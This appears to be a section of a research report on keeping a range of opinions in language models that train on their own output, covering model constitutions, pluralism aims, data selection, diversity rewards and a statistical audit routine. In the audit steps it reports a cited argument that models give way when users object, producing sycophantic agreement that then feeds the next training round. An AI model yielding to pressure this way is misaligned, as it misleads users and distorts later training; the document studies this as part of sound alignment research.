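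OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. As a general rule, OpenAI wants its models to fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* stresses intellectual freedom, meaning that a model should help people explore sensitive topics without promoting an agenda.

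Such documents can also shape the training data. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to generate synthetic data and rank responses. Some convergence is therefore intended, but ranking, like any unequal selection, can also pass on unintended preferences. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, objects that particular groups write these constitutions, so the models may pick up those groups' cultural outlook.

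### Three kinds of pluralism

Advocates of pluralistic alignment think a model should serve people with different values, but they don't all want it to behave the same way. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model faithfully adopts a perspective on request. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

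Suppose 60% of the public supports a car ban, 30% opposes it and 10% is undecided, and 100 users ask a model about it.

| Aim | What the users would get | What harmful narrowing would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | 100 answers that each set out the reasonable positions | one side's case disappears from the answers |
| Steerable | whichever side each user asks for | the model can no longer argue one side well |
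| Distributional | about 60 answers for, 30 against and 10 undecided | the split moves away from 60:30:10 |

The Overton version suits advice, where picking one of several reasonable answers would be arbitrary. Its main danger is false balance. Sorensen and colleagues therefore separate reasonable answers from correct ones, which can be conclusively verified or which the overwhelming majority of people accept, though someone still has to decide which answers fall into each group. The researchers suggest stating how much support each view has, but note that language models struggled to do this.

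The argument for steerability is that a model tied to one outlook is of little use to people who don't share it, but instructing a model to answer as a particular group would risks stereotyping that group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes checking whether the instruction moves the model closer to the group's real answers. The Russian example from GlobalOpinionQA fails this check. Before the instruction, the model understated Russians' disapproval of sex between unmarried adults, and the instruction made it overstate that disapproval by a larger margin.

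Matching a population's opinions is useful for simulating that population, for instance when piloting a survey. It is harder to defend as a general aim, because the model would voice harmful opinions as often as people hold them, and the developer of a worldwide chatbot would have to decide whose opinions to match. Sorensen and colleagues also accept that randomness is unwelcome wherever a model's behaviour needs tight control. But they report early evidence that standard alignment training makes models less distributionally pluralistic, so developers may be losing this variety without choosing to.

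Research on the three aims is uneven. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* found 29 works that specified both an aim and a human population for comparison. Only four dealt with Overton pluralism, and none of those four examined countries or subgroups separately.

These aims conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can apply them to different things. The developer can keep honesty and the refusal to help with weapons fixed, keep tone steady unless a user asks for another, and keep contested positions available. For self-training, this means the training pool needs more variety than any single answer shows, since even a model that always presents both sides has to learn the opposing case from its training data.

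### Old data and narrow references

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the remedy with the most support, which is to add generated text to the earlier data instead of replacing that data. It is also one of the few remedies that researchers have tried on models trained repeatedly on their own political text, and it stopped the drift to the right in Wang's small GPT-2 model.

Accumulation loses much of its protection once a developer starts choosing which generated texts to add. Suppose opinions lie along a scale and the developer keeps all earlier texts. Each round, the developer adds as many texts as the original dataset held, choosing the quarter of the new texts closest to the centre. By the reasoning of Qiao and colleagues, the variance of the accumulated pool would fall to about 10% of its original value after ten rounds. Reaching 1% would take about 120 rounds, because each new batch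 makes up a smaller share of the growing pool.

Their simulations show the same contrast for data that don't follow a bell curve. After 200 rounds, accumulation alone kept 95–104% of the original spread, while adding selection towards a narrow reference left less than 15%. Raising the sample from 100 to 500 per round didn't help.

Choosing data by comparison with real examples can help preserve variety if the reference examples are broad. Qiao and colleagues studied references that cover only part of the subject, as might happen when a hospital can see only its own records. They divided real images unevenly among ten parties, ran ten rounds of training, and measured how much of the real variety the output covered. On pictures of everyday objects and animals, three existing selection methods scored 0.35 to 0.47, compared with 0.48 for random choice. Two methods that combined information from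 all ten parties scored 0.57 and 0.58. For faces, however, even the existing methods beat random choice, perhaps because faces share so much structure.

They also ran one test on text, in which they trained Llama 2 repeatedly on news and kept the generated texts that scored best on ROUGE against technology articles. The model then did worse on other topics than one trained on a random selection. ROUGE measures word overlap, which this test rewarded and a novelty filter would penalise, so the result doesn't apply directly to novelty filters. The researchers also didn't label opinions. But a developer who judged political essays against one newspaper's archive would be taking a similar risk. Combining references from several sources helps only if the sources disagree, and Qiao and colleagues warn that a biased majority could impose its bias on everyone.

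### Several models instead of one

Another idea is to divide training among several models so that they don't all lose the same things. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, split a fixed set of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model, so with 16 models each had a sixteenth of the data. After each round they pooled and shuffled the models' output, then divided it equally among them for the next round, keeping the total amount of data the same.

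They scored each group by its perplexity on real text, averaged over all rounds so far. A single OPT model with 125 million parameters did best if the experiment stopped within three rounds. Over ten rounds, four models did best, and the best number of models was still rising in a run of 20 rounds. With the 350-million-parameter version, 16 models did best over ten rounds. Splitting the data thus worsens performance right away, because each model learns from less, but it helps more the longer the loop runs.

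The reason it works is less certain. Hodel and West suggest that text from another model can teach a model something its own text can't. They also suggest an explanation unrelated to variety, that once the data have become poor, training each model on less data does less harm. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text narrowed the gaps between the groups but barely changed the best number.

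The experiment measured only prediction, so it doesn't show whether a group of models would keep both sides of a debate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that giving some models more weight can't bring back a perspective that none of them has. Since current models already resemble one another, a developer would need to choose models trained on different sources rather than simply add more.

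### Rewarding variety

Preference training can also reward variety directly. Jack Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta introduced a method for this in 2025 called DivPO (diverse preference optimisation). The developer samples many answers to a prompt and scores their quality. The most unusual of the good answers becomes the chosen answer, the most ordinary of the poor ones becomes the rejected answer, and DPO then proceeds as normal. In the tests, models invented people and wrote short stories.

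DivPO's effect depends on how the developer measures unusualness. If the measure is rare words, DivPO has the same weakness as R-Zero's penalty, and a rewording of the majority view can be selected. DARLING, which Tianjian Li and colleagues proposed later that year, trains a classifier to recognise answers that mean the same thing. It then multiplies each answer's quality score by a score for how different it is from the others. The researchers tested it on general requests, creative writing and competition mathematics, so its effect on opinions is unknown. Like other methods that compare meaning, it could also reward new arguments for the same side.

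A developer could sort answers by stance instead, much as Prism's coverage reward sorts problems by topic, but this creates a new problem. Suppose a loop keeps answers in proportion to their quality score multiplied by the share of answers that take the other side. A quality check favours "for" by 1.2 to 1. If p is the share "for", the next share is

p′ = 1.2p(1 − p) / [1.2p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p] = 1.2 / 2.2 ≈ 55%

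The starting share cancels out, so this reward would bring back a minority view that had fallen to 5%, but it would also turn a question on which 95% of people agree into a near-even debate. It suits questions where the developer wants every side represented, not settled questions, where it would create false balance.

Some researchers have trained models specifically on ranges of views. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a main model with several models of particular communities, and needed another model to summarise their output. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* describes training one small model to present several perspectives by itself. This work doesn't show whether this range of views would survive if the model then trained on its own answers for ten generations.

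### Asking for a spread of answers

Prompting takes less effort than any of these methods. In verbalised sampling, which Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues proposed in 2025, the user asks for several answers with a probability for each. They reported 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with ordinary prompts. They argue that human raters prefer familiar-sounding text, so preference training makes a model's single best answer too typical, while asking for several answers with probabilities draws on more of what it learned before that training.

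This might work for opinions, since models can describe public disagreement better than their default answers reflect it. But a model asked for five views on a car ban might invent a position nobody holds, or give five versions of one view. Tests by Schaeffer and colleagues give reason for caution, since prompts for originality raised embedding scores much more clearly than they raised the number of ideas.

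None of these remedies is ready to rely on alone. The most defensible starting point for a loop that handles contested questions is probably to keep the human data, make sure they contain real disagreement, and restart from the original model each round. The other methods need testing on stances first, and developers who use them need a way to tell whether they are working.

### An audit routine

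A workable audit repeats the same measurement on every generation:

1. **Fix a panel of contested questions before training begins.** Pourdavood's test of Claude Sonnet is a useful model. It took 55 questions from the World Values Survey on which answers differ widely between cultures, and asked each both directly and as a request for advice. The panel should also include some settled questions, where agreement is the intended result. None of the questions should enter the training data.
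2. **Collect free-text answers.** Prompts, sampling settings and the number of answers should stay the same throughout, with a separate random seed for each answer. Some conversations should continue for a second turn in which the user objects. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that models tend to give way under this kind of pressure, and that the resulting agreement then enters the preference data for the next generation. First answers alone would miss it.
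3. **Label the answers with a frozen judge.** The judge should see them in random order, without knowing which generation wrote them. A saved copy of an open model is safest. During Schaeffer and colleagues' study of the Artificial Hivemind, providers withdrew two of the 15 models it used. People should check a sample from every generation, because a judge that reads the first model's prose well may misread the tenth's. When OpenAI had a model rank answers according to its Model Spec, it warned that the rankings would depend partly on which model did the job.
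4. **Compare with people.** The reference should come from human answers to the same questions, with its own margin of error. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen people is accurate to about 3 points either way, but a subgroup of 50 only to about 14.
5. **Report every generation separately.** The report should give the share of each stance, the refusal rate, the variety of reasons and the usual measures of wording.

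A single measure of distance from public opinion isn't enough for the last two steps. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives an example in which people split 70:20:10 among three answers and a model splits 70:30:0. Only a tenth of the model's answers would have to change to match, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten holds. In another example, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer option A. The model swaps the two groups' preferences, but its overall split still matches the population's 50:50.

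### How many answers are enough?

Suppose 30% of the original model's answers oppose the car ban, and the auditor wants to notice if opposition falls to 20%. The usual formula for comparing two shares gives the number of answers needed from each generation:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed (the significance level). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power). The term in square brackets reflects how much random samples vary, and the denominator is the square of the change. Small changes are therefore expensive to detect:

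| Fall in the minority stance | Answers needed per generation |
|---|---|
| 30% to 20% | about 290 |
| 30% to 25% | about 1,250 |
| 10% to 5% | about 430 |
| 2% to 1% | about 2,300 |

The 290 answers must be independent. If the auditor collects ten answers to each of many prompts, the answers to the same prompt will resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the auditor needs 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as many answers, or about 810.

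Labelling mistakes also raise the number of answers needed. A judge that mislabels a tenth of answers in each direction would measure rates of 30% and 20% as 34% and 26%. The measured fall is 8 points instead of 10, and detecting it takes about 510 answers.

Developers should compare each generation with the original model as well as with the previous generation. If opposition fell by 3 percentage points per round, it would take about 3,500 answers to detect the change between neighbouring generations. After four rounds, opposition would have fallen from 30% to 18%, and 290 answers would usually be enough to detect the difference from the original model.

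### Costs and false alarms

An audit needs 159,500 answers if it covers the original model and the models from ten rounds of training, with 50 questions and 290 answers per question from each model. A company that trains models can afford to generate and label these answers by machine. Human checking is slower and takes about 106 hours if people check one answer in 50 and spend two minutes on each.

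Testing 50 questions at the 5% level would produce an average of 2.5 false alarms per generation, even if no view had changed. A remedy that takes little extra compute is to collect fresh answers from both models for the flagged questions, and to raise the alarm only if the same change appears again. This cuts the average to about 0.06, but the chance of catching a real fall from 30% to 20% also drops, from 80% to 64%.

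Some statistically sound alarms will not indicate damage, because new evidence may have settled a question or a developer may have decided that the model should stop defending a position. Sorensen and colleagues' distinction between reasonable and correct answers can help identify these cases, but only if someone applies it before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer could explain away any loss by reclassifying the question as settled. An outside group could keep the list of which questions count as settled and record its reasons for each change.

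Even a confirmed fall doesn't prove that the wording filter caused it. Two loops can differ by luck, and collecting thousands more answers from the same two models won't reveal whether they did. The auditor needs several filtered loops and several unfiltered ones. With three of each, the filtered loops would be the three narrowest by chance one time in 20. Running six loops would raise the total to 957,000 answers, and the models would also have to be trained.
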